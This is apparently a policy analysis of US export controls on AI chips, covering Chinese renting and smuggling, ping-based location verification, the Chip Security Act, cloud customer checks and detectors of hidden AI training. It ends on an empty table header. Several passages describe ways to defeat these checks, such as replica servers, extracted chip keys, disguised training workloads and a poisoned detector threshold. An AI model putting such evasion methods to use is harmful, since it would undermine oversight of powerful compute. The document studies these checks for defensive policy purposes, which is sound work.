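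The figures of 670,000 for renting and 140,000 for smuggling can't be compared directly, because the first measures computing power available at one time and the second counts chips that arrived in one year. Smuggled chips accumulate, so two or three years at the CNAS median would come to 280,000 or 420,000 chips, and more in H100 equivalents once smugglers moved on to Blackwells. If smuggling was near the top of the CNAS range, it could have exceeded renting.

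Megaspeed alone imported almost as many chips in about 17 months as CNAS's median estimate of all the chips smuggled into China in 2024, and it did so openly enough for the imports to appear in customs data. By 2026, renting chips abroad probably gave Chinese companies more computing power than smuggling did, though the ratio between the two is very uncertain.

### Why the known cases are not a sample

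These cases were found because they left records. Datasection is a listed company and has to tell investors about big contracts. Megaspeed's chips passed through two countries whose import records a data company sells. The Shanghai rack was discovered because its owner borrowed money against it. A private company that paid cash in a country with closed customs records would probably have escaped notice, and it is not known how many such companies there are.

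The known cases are biased in more than one direction. Smuggling is harder to find because smugglers hide it, but prosecutors look for it and can seize documents. Companies that rented chips had less reason to hide because renting was legal, but that also meant no prosecutor was looking. Reporters are drawn to large deals, so the average known case is probably bigger than the average real one.

The same companies appear in several of these cases. Aivres supplied INF Tech's landlord and Megaspeed, and Alibaba appears in both the Megaspeed records and the Thai investigation. A concentrated market would be easier to regulate, but this overlap is only weak evidence of one because the searches were not independent. Reporters read each other's stories, and after one of them finds Aivres in a customs database, the others will look it up too.

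The cases can show that a route existed, and sometimes its minimum size, but not what share of the chips in Malaysia were used by Chinese companies or what share of those companies' work would have worried the US government. In most cases, what the tenant trained isn't public.

### Was it just ordinary trade?

Nvidia and the companies involved have a strong legal argument. BIS knew about cloud leakage in 2023 and did not restrict it, and companies then did on a large scale what the rules allowed. Nvidia said in December 2026 that its policy was to comply with export controls and follow the government's lists of prohibited customers, and Megaspeed was not on the Entity List until November 2026. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) describes Megaspeed as suspected of selling remote access to Chinese companies. That alone would not have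 been an offence, and neither was what Indosat did.

The deals can also be explained commercially. Alibaba owns Lazada, a large online shop in Southeast Asia, and ByteDance has an enormous number of users outside China, so both would need computing power near their customers even without export controls. Large advance payments are also usual for neoclouds.

The argument that this was legal is mostly convincing for the renting itself. Nothing public suggests that INF Tech, Tencent or ByteDance broke US law by using these chips. The argument is weaker for Megaspeed's purchases, because it depends on who really controlled the company, and it does not hold at all for a GB300 rack in Shanghai. It also addresses only legality, even though a model that Alibaba trains in Malaysia is as good as one it trains at home.

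The US government later accepted part of the commercial argument. Its November 2026 rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). To use that exemption honestly, a provider has to know whether its tenant is using the chips to run a recommendation system or to train a language model.

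## 2024 to 2026: attempts to verify where chips are

Bloomberg traced the GB300 rack in Shanghai through a serial number in a loan file. Smuggled chips won't always leave such a record, so BIS needs a more regular way to find out where chips are after they are sold. For a long time, it mostly sent people to check in person. Researchers, and later Nvidia, have been working on ways for the chip itself to provide evidence of its location.

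### Sending an inspector

BIS can visit a foreign buyer to carry out an end-use check. It can do this before granting a licence, to see whether the buyer is a real company with a plausible use for the goods, or after delivery, to see whether the goods are still there. BIS combines the findings with trade data, intelligence, industry tips and companies' own disclosures, according to *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), an interview with Jacob Feldgoise of CSET about a study of location checks.

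*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) proposes that, before a thorough inspection of a data centre, the company send the inspectors its licence, serial numbers, shipping records, a map of its racks and the names of the staff who will show them round. During the visit, the inspectors would compare a random sample of chips with the list of serial numbers and take photographs.

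The sample can be quite small. If 5 per cent of the chips are missing, 60 serial numbers picked at random from the list will include at least one missing chip about 95 per cent of the time:

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95

If only 1 per cent are missing, the inspectors need to check about 300.

Getting a reliable list is harder. BIS's licence and shipping records show what a buyer has received over the years, not what should be in the building today, and ordinary record-keeping rules don't require an inventory. (Data centres that BIS has approved in advance do have to keep one.)

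The racks may also be fake. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants set up non-working replica servers, with the manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers, to replace the ones they had already shipped to China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from the data centre's local law firm during the inspection. An inspector who counted racks, as David Sacks had suggested in 2025, could have found the expected number. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to check identities, examine the stickers for tampering and test whether the equipment works.

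Even an honest count shows where the chips are only on the day of the visit. If an inspector finds every chip in place on 1 March, the owner can fly the racks elsewhere on 2 March, and nobody will notice until the next visit. Monthly visits to 100 data centres would mean 1,200 inspections a year and still leave gaps of several weeks. An owner who knows the date in advance may also be able to borrow racks from another site to replace missing ones.

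BIS doesn't have the staff for this. Avellar and Grunewald blame its small budget and outdated technology, and think that even the $450 million the Trump administration requested for 2027 would not fully close the gap. They suggest that BIS accredit private auditors to do some of the work, which would require a new accreditation system. An auditor paid by the data centre also has a reason to please its customer, so BIS would have to check the auditors too.

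Researchers disagree about some of the cheaper substitutes for a visit. One is a random return request, in which BIS picks a serial number and the owner has 24 to 48 hours to send that chip to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Data centres already replace faulty chips, about 0.45 per cent a year in one group of 1,056, so a few more removals would not be much of a burden. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method highly, while CSET judged that posting chips to an inspector was not secure enough. CSET's concern is reasonable, because somebody could put the right serial number on the wrong chip. It would help if embassy staff could switch the chip on and test its cryptographic identity.

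| Method | A way to defeat it | Avellar and Grunewald's rating | CSET's view, from Tavenner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in person | Replica servers, moving chips between visits | High | Meets its criteria |
| Live or recorded video | AI-generated footage | Medium | Not secure enough |
| Returning a random chip | Swapped serial numbers | High | Not secure enough |
| Timing a chip's replies | Stolen keys, compromised servers | High | Meets its criteria |

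CSET's criteria were that a method should be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. During a video inspection, the inspector can ask staff to hold up a code or open a particular rack, which makes faking harder. But an inspection of a declared building, by video or in person, can't find chips in an undeclared one. Avellar and Grunewald recall that nuclear inspectors in Iraq in the 1980s relied too heavily on checking declared facilities and missed a secret weapons programme.

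### What a fast reply proves

Timing a chip's replies is usually called delay-based or ping-based location verification. It relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, and it works like this:

1. A trusted server at a known location sends the chip a random number, called a challenge, and starts a clock.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret cryptographic key held in its hardware. Each chip has its own key.
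3. The signed reply arrives and the server stops the clock. It then checks the signature, which shows that this particular chip replied and that it could not have prepared the answer in advance.
4. The server converts the time into the greatest distance at which the chip could possibly be.

The signal has to go there and back, so the limit is:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time ÷ 2

Suppose a chip replies to a server in Singapore in 1.5 milliseconds. Light in a vacuum covers about 300,000 km a second, which gives:

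300,000 × 0.0015 ÷ 2 = 225 km

The chip must be within about 225 km of the server, assuming the signal travels at the speed of light in a vacuum. It could be in Singapore, the Malaysian state of Johor or the Indonesian island of Batam, but not in China. Light travels about a third slower in optical fibre, so the true limit is probably nearer 150 km. The 225 km figure is safer for enforcement, though, because it holds whatever kind of link the owner uses.

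The same formula gives the fastest possible reply from any other place:

| Where the chip is | Distance from a server in Singapore | Fastest possible reply |
|---|---|---|
| Johor | 30 km | 0.2 milliseconds |
| Kuala Lumpur | 310 km | 2.1 milliseconds |
| Jakarta | 900 km | 6 milliseconds |
| Southern tip of Hainan, China | 1,980 km | 13 milliseconds |
| Shanghai | 3,800 km | 25 milliseconds |

Real replies take longer because cables bend, routers delay traffic, and the chip needs time to sign its reply. These delays make the chip look farther away than it is, and each extra millisecond adds 150 km to the maximum possible distance. The server can reduce the error by repeating the test and keeping the fastest reply, since one fast reply proves that the chip is close.

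A smuggler can add delay too, but this can only make a chip look farther away. The smuggler in Shanghai needs a reply within 1.5 milliseconds, and the fastest physically possible reply takes 25. Added delay would help only if the rule were badly designed. For example, if BIS investigated only chips that seemed to be in China, a smuggler could slow the replies until the chip might be anywhere. Requiring owners to prove that their chips are within a permitted area avoids this problem, because added delay would make the chip fail the test.

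Avellar and Grunewald warn that smugglers could also use unusually fast private cables to make a chip seem closer. The warning applies to estimates based on typical internet speeds. Suppose the checker assumes that signals average 100,000 km a second, because ordinary routes are slow and indirect. A chip on Hainan with a nearly straight fibre link could reply in about 20 milliseconds and would seem to be 1,000 km from Singapore, roughly as far as Jakarta. If the checker uses the speed of light instead, the same reply shows only that the chip is within 3,000 km, which doesn't rule out Hainan. Using the speed of light makes the test harder to cheat, but it requires more servers.

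Several servers can narrow the location further, since the chip must be inside all of their circles. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes a less strict alternative, in which the checker uses past delays from each server to estimate the chip's most likely position. Even so, CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is too coarse to tell neighbouring data centres apart. GPS is more precise but easier to fake, which is one reason IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* preferred measuring delays.

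### What the method depends on

The chip has to keep its key secret. If somebody extracts the key, an ordinary computer in Singapore can sign replies while the chip runs in Shanghai. Because each chip has its own key, somebody with 10,000 smuggled chips would have to extract 10,000 keys, unless they found a flaw that exposes all the keys at once.

The chip's built-in software raises a similar problem, because owners of older chips would have to install an update first and might later try to undo it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that the H100 appears to have some protection against this but that it is probably not secure enough, so the strongest version of the method could require new chips.

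The servers must be secure, because an attacker who controls one can report any delay they like. They must also be in the right places, which is most difficult near China's borders. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the border, so a server there would need a reply in under a millisecond to rule China out, while one in Singapore could allow 13 milliseconds. IAPS proposes a dense network of servers around the countries with the highest risk of smuggling.

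Finally, the chip has to reply regularly. One reply, like one visit, shows only where the chip was at that moment, but the server can send another request an hour later at almost no cost. A chip that stops replying may have broken down, or its owner may have switched it off to smuggle it to China. With a central register, BIS would at least know which chips should be replying, and it could send an inspector to see those that aren't.

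New chips also can't respond until somebody installs them and connects them to a network, so the method can't locate them during shipping and storage. For this stage, the US government has used cruder technology. Reuters reported in August 2025 that US authorities had secretly put location trackers in shipments at high risk of diversion, according to Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A smuggler who suspects a tracker can unpack the servers and look for it.

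The timing test would have been useful against the fraud alleged in the Super Micro case, because a replica has no key and can't sign a challenge. It might also have resolved some of the doubts about Megaspeed, because BIS could have asked which of the company's 136,000 chips had ever answered a challenge and followed up on the serial numbers of the rest.

### Trials and costs

Researchers have built a rudimentary version of location verification for the H100. Avellar and Grunewald, citing earlier IAPS work, estimate that developing the built-in software would cost under $1 million and running a network of servers would cost $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. At the price Megaspeed paid, four Blackwell racks cost more than $12.5 million. The estimates exclude investigating chips that fail the test, which would probably be the most expensive part.

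CSET compared the method with physical inspections in more than ten million simulated scenarios, and inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar. The simulations must have relied on assumptions about how often smugglers would beat the timing test, because nobody has much practical experience of this. The result is still fairly strong, and it is consistent with what we know about inspectors, who are expensive and can visit only one building at a time. CSET did see inspections as a useful supplement, mainly for following up suspicious results.

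Estimates of how long the method could take to be ready have shortened. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* estimated two to four years in June 2025. Avellar and Grunewald selected measures that should take about one year.

### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia sells chips that can prove their identity with a built-in key, and in 2025 it introduced an optional software tool called Fleet Intelligence. It later confirmed that it was developing location checks based on communication delays between chips and Nvidia's servers.

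On 30 November 2026, a week after BIS put Megaspeed on the Entity List, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence. Nvidia describes it as a tool customers can use to verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits, and says it covers more than 100,000 data centre chips. Megaspeed alone imported more than that. The tool is free, according to *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026).

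The requirement's effect depends on details that Nvidia has not announced. Voltgrid News points out that there is no start date, list of chips or stated penalty for a provider that refuses. Cryptographic proof of identity reportedly works only on Nvidia's Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin chips, which would leave out the H100. In its announcement, Nvidia promised that customers will be able to produce the data for an audit, but not that BIS will have a continuous view of it.

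A provider that wants more chips has a good reason to comply, because Nvidia can refuse to sell to it, but a smuggler who already has the chips can choose not to run the software. Nvidia also says it will keep visiting customers' sites, and its chief executive told the Senate that "no company alone can stop smuggling" (Huang (2026), in *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He had an interest in spreading the responsibility, but he is right that a chipmaker can't search a warehouse in Shenzhen or arrest its owner.

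### The Chip Security Act

Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to make such checks compulsory. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version on 26 March 2026, a week after the Super Micro indictment, as Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026) reported.

The committee's text gives the Commerce Department up to a year after the bill becomes law to require a "chip security mechanism" on controlled AI chips that companies export, reexport or transfer within a foreign country. The mechanism must, as far as practicable, reliably show whether someone has illegally diverted the chip. Under this wording, a chip already running in Malaysia would not need one until someone moved or sold it. The original bill would also have made exporters report credible evidence of diversion or tampering, according to CSIS's *The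 Architecture of AI Leadership*.

Under the Chip Security Act, Commerce could choose something much weaker than tracking, although people often describe the bill as a tracking mandate. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post by a self-described non-lawyer, points out that the text counts "periodic on-site audits" as a security mechanism. It does not require these audits to be random or unannounced, so an owner might have time to move incriminating equipment. Rehman also criticises the March version for having longer deadlines than the original, though these are upper limits and Commerce could act sooner.

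By July 2026 the Chip Security Act was likely to become part of the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), from Senator Banks's office. On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the text that the two chambers had negotiated. AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026), relaying a Bloomberg report, confirms that the defence bill includes the Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days.

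In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman who supports the bill, said in an interview that November that Nvidia's representatives had responded in private technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which relays the interview, adds that Nvidia never put this in writing and did not comment. Foster's account is second-hand, but Nvidia's announcement two weeks later makes it easier to believe, because it would be odd to require a tool that can't work.

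The trade associations also wanted the technology validated "at a global deployment scale" first. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, called this a Catch-22 because the associations opposed the deployment that would produce the evidence. Commerce could get around this problem by starting with new Blackwell chips in a few countries and learning how often honest owners fail the test.

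### Seals, usage limits and remote disabling

Location checks detect a violation but do nothing to the chip. Some researchers want hardware that also resists tampering or enforces rules.

The mildest proposal is tamper evidence, a seal or enclosure that shows if somebody has opened it. Nuclear inspectors put their cameras in such containers. On an AI chip, a stronger version could erase the chip's secret key when it detects an intrusion. The processor would still work, but it could no longer pass as the registered chip.

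Usage limits go further. One example is BIS's 2023 idea of chips that work together only in groups of 256. Another is a chip that would run for a fixed number of hours or operations and then need a signed renewal from the manufacturer or a regulator. The chip itself would then enforce the kind of daily authorization that an American operator could require of its machines in Abu Dhabi.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements* discusses a more general design called FlexHEG, in which a secure processor accompanies the AI chip and enforces rules on its use. If the processor worked well enough, a regulator could rely on the rules wherever the chip was, and location would hardly matter. Adding location checks to the processor would be easier than making it secure, because it would have to withstand attacks by a capable state that had the chip in its laboratory and unlimited time. A flaw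 might also be impossible to repair in chips already sold.

Remote disabling, often called a kill switch, would let the seller turn a chip off by sending it a command. The United States could then control chips after the sale without relying on the buyer or the host government. Anybody who stole the signing key would have the same control, and could perhaps turn off thousands of chips in hospitals and banks at once. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund points out that the Chip Security Act has a clause against requiring kill switches or geofencing (making a chip stop working outside a permitted area).

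### The dispute over backdoors

The distinction between checking a chip and disabling it did not reassure China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors", or hidden means of access, in the H20, a weaker chip designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls to track chips. Nvidia denied that its chips had backdoors and argued that deliberately adding one would make everybody less secure.

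Location checks raise a security concern because they need a protected key and a way for an outside server to reach the chip, and any new software may have bugs. Some operators keep sensitive clusters off the internet, and they would have to open a connection or let the checker put a trusted server inside the building.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund replies that chips already send out a lot of data about their temperature and power use, so a location check requires little technical change. The Center could have added that Nvidia already supplies the chips' drivers and built-in software, which have far more control over the hardware than a location check that signs a random number. A customer who trusts Nvidia with those takes on little extra risk by adding the check, especially if outsiders can inspect the code.

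This answers the technical objection better than the political one. A foreign government may trust Nvidia's engineers and still worry about what the US government will order them to do. Congress can amend the clause against kill switches, and once every chip reports to a server, further requirements will be easier to impose. CSIS asks whether such measures would preserve global trust in American technology.

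The evidence suggests that buyers outside China would mostly tolerate location checks. G42 included them in its plans for the Regulated Technology Environment, and Huawei had too few chips to offer large customers an alternative. China's complaint is weaker evidence of lost trust than it looks, because the Chinese government already wanted its companies to buy domestic chips. I expect compulsory remote disabling to meet much more resistance, including from American allies.

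### The right place and the wrong user

INF Tech's cluster in Jakarta and the Osaka cluster that Tencent reportedly used would have passed every test described here, because the chips were where they were supposed to be.

Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* made this objection when the Chip Security Act first appeared. A chip in Singapore might be hosting routine cloud work for an American firm, or it might be helping to train a model for a front company linked to China, and its location would be the same in both cases. The article concludes that officials would learn little from location data without a great deal of other information. That understates how useful the data is against smuggling, where a chip's presence in Shanghai is itself the violation, but it is correct about chips that are rented out.

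Better location checks may increase demand for rented chips, since a company that can no longer get smuggled hardware can look for a cloud provider instead. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Tang and Tran, 2026) already described remote cloud access as the "path of least resistance". Finding restricted companies that rent chips this way requires checking the providers' customers.

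## 2024 to 2026: attempts to verify who is using the chips

Cloud providers have traditionally collected very little information about their customers. In 2021 the Commerce Department asked what American providers collected before they opened an account. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) reports that the answers varied, but that an email address and a means of payment were normal. Those details don't show whether the customer's ultimate parent company is in China.

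### What a provider can check

Know-your-customer checks usually begin with documents. Avellar and Grunewald want chip sellers, in high-risk cases, to collect the customer's registration number, the names of its directors and large shareholders, and the addresses where the chips will run. A cloud provider could ask for much the same, then compare the names with the Entity List and other US blacklists. This catches a blacklisted company that uses its own name, but most Chinese companies are not on any list, and the chip rules still treat them as Chinese.

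The provider therefore has to trace ownership by looking up the customer's shareholders in a company register, then their shareholders, and so on until it reaches owners that have no shareholders themselves. Each step may lead to another country, and some countries don't publish who owns companies. Commercial services automate the search, but Avellar and Grunewald warn that a service with incomplete or outdated data may miss a well-hidden owner. Tracing shares can also miss a lender or large customer that controls a company without owning any of it, which was part of the problem with Megaspeed.

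Payment records help because a bank transfer names an account holder. If a company with no revenue pays millions of dollars in advance, the money must have come from another source. Network records show the addresses from which people log in, but a user in Shanghai can connect through a relay in Singapore and appear to be there. Login addresses would also not have flagged the engineers who flew to Kuala Lumpur with suitcases of hard drives, because they were in Malaysia.

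Finally, the provider's billing records show how much computing power the customer uses and when. Avellar and Grunewald rate even thorough customer checks as only moderately effective, partly because a chip seller carries them out before the sale and can't use them to monitor the buyer afterwards. A cloud provider is better placed to monitor its customer, who uses its service every day.

### One order, from the chips to the parent

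Suppose a provider in Malaysia owns 10,000 H100s. A reseller in Singapore asks to rent 4,096 of them for 90 days on behalf of a customer, NewCo, which registered in Thailand four months ago. NewCo's only shareholder is a holding company in a country with a closed register. The holding company belongs to ParentCo, an AI developer in Shanghai. All of these companies are invented. At five dollars per chip-hour, the price that Heim and Egan assumed in 2023, the order is worth:

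4,096 × 24 × 90 × $5 ≈ $44 million

| Party | What it can find out | What it may never learn |
|---|---|---|
| Server maker that sold the chips | Who the provider is and who owns it | That the reseller exists |
| Provider | The reseller's papers, chip-hours, power draw, traffic, login addresses | NewCo's name |
| Reseller | NewCo's papers, its director, the account that paid | Who owns the holding company |
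| NewCo's local director | Who gives the instructions | What ParentCo will do with the model |
| ParentCo | The whole arrangement | |
| BIS | What the others report or investigators discover | Most of it, if the rental needs no licence |

The first gap in information about who is using the chips is between the provider and the reseller. A contract could close this gap by requiring the reseller to give the provider its customers' names. But the reseller has a good commercial reason to refuse, because a provider that knows who NewCo is can offer it a cheaper deal directly.

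The second break, between NewCo and its owner, is harder to repair. If NewCo's director signs a false statement, the reseller can discover the lie only through a register, a bank or an informant. Avellar and Grunewald also suggest comparing a customer's stated use with its line of business, but they consider this a weak check because a front company can choose a business that explains its consumption. NewCo could plausibly say that it is developing a Thai language model, and that might be true of some of the work.

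The reseller knows that NewCo is four months old and has no products. The provider knows that the machines have run at full load since the first day and that every login comes through a relay. Each fact has an innocent explanation, since all start-ups are new and many companies use relays for security. Together the facts would justify some questions, but neither company has all of them unless the two share information.

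### The 2024 proposal

The January 2024 proposal addressed sales through resellers. It would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers and to make their foreign resellers verify theirs. According to Arnold & Porter (2024), a law firm, providers would also have had to certify their procedures every year and collect the same information from each foreign reseller. They would thus have had to answer for the paperwork of foreign companies they didn't control.

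Providers would also have had to report some training runs, specifically when they had "knowledge" of a transaction with a foreign customer that could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* notes that officials could infer such knowledge from wilful blindness. The proposal was mainly aimed at hackers, who rent American servers for an attack and then move to new ones. A Chinese company could have identified itself honestly and still rented the chips, unless Commerce used a separate power to block customers or countries with a record of such attacks.

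Companies had objected to the cost of identity checks when Commerce first consulted them in 2021. Some commenters thought criminals would get past the checks, and others feared losing business to foreign providers. Commerce offered exemptions to providers with good security practices. It also excluded American providers' foreign subsidiaries from the rule, according to Kelley Drye (2024), another law firm. The rule would therefore not have covered the Malaysian provider in the example even if it had been a subsidiary of an American cloud company.

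The proposal lost part of its legal basis in January 2025, when President Trump rescinded President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which was the source of the duty to report training runs. The identity checks came from a different order, which Trump had signed on the last full day of his first term. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, still listed the whole proposal as unfinished in March 2025.

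### The warning signs of May 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued guidance to chip sellers on 13 May 2025, the day it gave up the AI Diffusion Rule. *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) lists 11 warning signs. One is a customer that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, when the controls began. Another is a data centre that can't confirm it has enough power and cooling for the servers it has ordered. The last is a cloud provider that "does not or cannot affirm" that its users are not headquartered in China.

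BIS also advised sellers to check when a new customer was incorporated and to look more closely at data centres able to run more than 10 megawatts of such servers. Heim estimates two kilowatts per B200, so 10 megawatts would supply about 5,000 chips. A building that held only INF Tech's 2,304 chips would have used less than half that power.

Under this guidance, the server maker would ask the Malaysian provider to declare that it was not giving anyone access to train models on behalf of Chinese companies. The suggested declaration covers anyone on whose behalf the training takes place, not just the provider's direct customer, a Singaporean reseller, so an honest provider would have to ask the reseller about NewCo before signing. If the provider refused to sign, the server maker would have to treat that as a warning sign and investigate, but the sale would not be automatically banned.

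The legal restriction was much narrower than the declaration. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), published the same day, says that a seller may need a licence if it knows that a cloud provider will use the chips to train models for a company headquartered in a D:5 country or Macau, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. The same applies to Americans who help with such training.

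BIS added that a licence might be needed even for chips a provider already had, because a new use or user can amount to an in-country transfer. This came closer to regulating rental than the 2009 letter had, since it could apply without the chips being moved. However, it covered only the same military and weapons purposes. If ParentCo wanted to train an ordinary chatbot, the provider could lawfully rent it the chips. BIS could punish knowing support for a weapons programme, but otherwise it was asking companies to be more careful than the law required.

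The guidance also forbids "self-blinding", or deliberately avoiding information that would trigger a licence requirement. Avellar and Grunewald give the example of telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing how they will use the product. BIS could also put a foreign company on the Entity List for training such models even if the company had broken no rule, so a Malaysian provider had at least some reason to worry about NewCo.

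### Lists of remote users

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) asked for customers' names directly, but only for chips going to China and Macau. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, and chips of similar or lower performance. If an exporter met conditions that included the laboratory tests and the cap on sales relative to the American market, BIS would no longer presume denial and would judge the application case by case.

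The exporter had to list every intended remote user that was located in Belarus, China, Cuba, Iran, Macau, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent company was there. It also had to describe how the recipient checked its customers. If the recipient rented out the chips, the exporter had to verify that the recipient would not pass the weights of any model trained on them to an end user not listed on the licence, unless BIS agreed. Blacklisted and military users could not have even remote access to the finished models. Few earlier rules had covered the models trained on the chips as well as the chips themselves.

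The exporter would have to get most of this information from the recipient, a company in China that would have good reason to keep the list short and uncontroversial. BIS said it would "routinely confirm" relevant parts of the certifications, by whatever methods it thought appropriate. It expected about 100 more applications a year and estimated that they would add 28.3 hours of paperwork, or 17 minutes each. That estimate excludes the recipient's own work, but 17 minutes is still too little time to trace the owners of a cloud company's customers. The rule sets no schedule for updating the list when new tenants arrive, though BIS could include one in an individual licence.

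Oddly, the rules required a data centre in China to disclose its remote users to get H200s, but allowed one in Malaysia to buy the much faster Blackwells without a licence and without disclosing NewCo.

### The Cloud Security Act

On 26 June 2026, US Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and John Moolenaar, a Republican, introduced the Cloud Security Act. The bill would let cloud providers voluntarily report suspected misuse by customers linked to US adversaries, according to *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026), by the news agency IANS. The sponsors said that existing law barred companies from disclosing customers' content or records to the government, so providers might fear breaking the law if they reported a suspicious customer.

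Ripon Advance's *Moolenaar’s bipartisan bill would protect U.S. export controls for AI chips* (2026) describes a stricter bill, which would require American cloud companies to run know-your-customer checks to find out whether certain foreign entities were using data centres in the United States to train AI models. The two accounts are compatible if the bill made the checks compulsory and left the reports voluntary. The sponsors' statements suggest that it did, since Gottheimer talked about giving companies legal clarity to report and Moolenaar about requiring them to verify their users. On either account, the bill focused on American providers and would not have affected a Malaysian provider renting to NewCo.

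### What the bill for chip-hours reveals

A cloud provider that can't identify a customer can still assess the customer's workload. Heim and colleagues argued in 2024 that providers already hold enough non-confidential information to estimate how much computation a customer uses and what type it is.

The amount is the easier of the two. The provider multiplies the number of chips by the rental time in seconds and the chip's top speed. For NewCo's order, with 16-bit numbers, this gives:

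4,096 × 7,776,000 × 990 trillion ≈ 3.2 × 10^25 operations

At 40 per cent of top speed, NewCo would have done about 1.3 × 10^25 operations. Even at top speed with 8-bit numbers, which double the speed, the total would stay below 10^26. The provider can therefore rule out a training run at that threshold on this order alone, without reading any files.

The provider can't rule out that NewCo has placed similar orders elsewhere. Eight such orders, with the chips running at 40 per cent of top speed, would reach 10^26 operations. Dividing a training run among providers used to be impractical because the chips had to exchange results constantly, but *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that newer methods need far less communication. The computers that trained the model INTELLECT-1 over the internet synchronised only once every 38 minutes. A provider might notice large transfers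 between its own machines and a rival's data centre, but the two companies would have to share information to learn what the transfers were for.

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance Is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that cloud providers can detect deliberate splitting. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) points out that this conclusion depends on each provider being able to recognise training on its own machines.

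### Telling training from other work

A finished model only runs data forwards through its layers. Training also involves working backwards to calculate how to change each parameter, which takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, and then making the changes. Training therefore uses roughly three times as much energy for the same amount of text. In a large cluster, power use also dips regularly during training, often about once a second, when the chips exchange results.

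Rahman and Tajdari looked for these differences in nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use. They took each reading once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip, then trained a classifier to decide whether a chip was training an AI model. The classifier was right 98.2 per cent of the time and gave false alarms in 3.06 per cent of the cases without training.

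That false-alarm rate would be a nuisance in a large data centre. If 10 out of 1,000 machines were secretly being used for training, a single check would flag all or nearly all of them, along with about 30 machines that weren't. A provider would have to monitor for longer before accusing anyone, which helps only if the same non-training programs don't trigger the alarm every time.

Rahman and Tajdari then spent five rounds trying to deceive their own classifier. In the last round, they gave the evader access to the classifier's internal workings. One tactic was to run a copy of the classifier beside the training program and switch to other work whenever the copy detected signs of training. Such tactics evaded the existing version up to 94 per cent of the time, though retraining made it much better at recognising them. Hiding training across several chips was far less successful, because communication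 between the chips revealed it. This is encouraging, since training a large model requires many chips.

The method works only if the readings are genuine. If NewCo rents whole machines and installs its own software, it may be able to send the provider false readings. Two other experiments avoided this problem by measuring the current in the power cable of a single H200 with an external probe, which the chip's user can't reprogram.

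*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, taking 10 million measurements a second. Gargiulo and Kulp tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use, which slowed the training by 28 to 69 per cent. The most successful disguise trained only a small set of added parameters and hid the updates among many ordinary requests. An extra test for the brief dip in power during an update caught most of those cases too.

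*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) reversed the approach by recording the operator's declared work and flagging anything that looked different, so the detector needed no examples of cheating. It found all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and gave one false alarm in 8.8 hours. One alarm is too little data for a reliable rate, but at that rate 4,096 chips would produce about 465 false alarms an hour.

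Kimpson's detector also needs its alarm threshold set from a recording that contains no training. In one test, he added 18 five-second samples of training to the 340 samples used to set the threshold. Those 90 seconds made the detector miss one disguised training run completely, with no sign that anything was wrong.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, proposed moving the meter to the building's power supply, where it needs only two readings a second. They searched simulated data for the rhythm of a large training run, because real measurements of whole facilities are proprietary. The most effective way to disguise a run was to vary the amount of work in each step. In small training experiments, this required 93 per cent more computation to reach the same result.

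| Study | Where it measures | Result without disguise | Hardest case |
|---|---|---|---|
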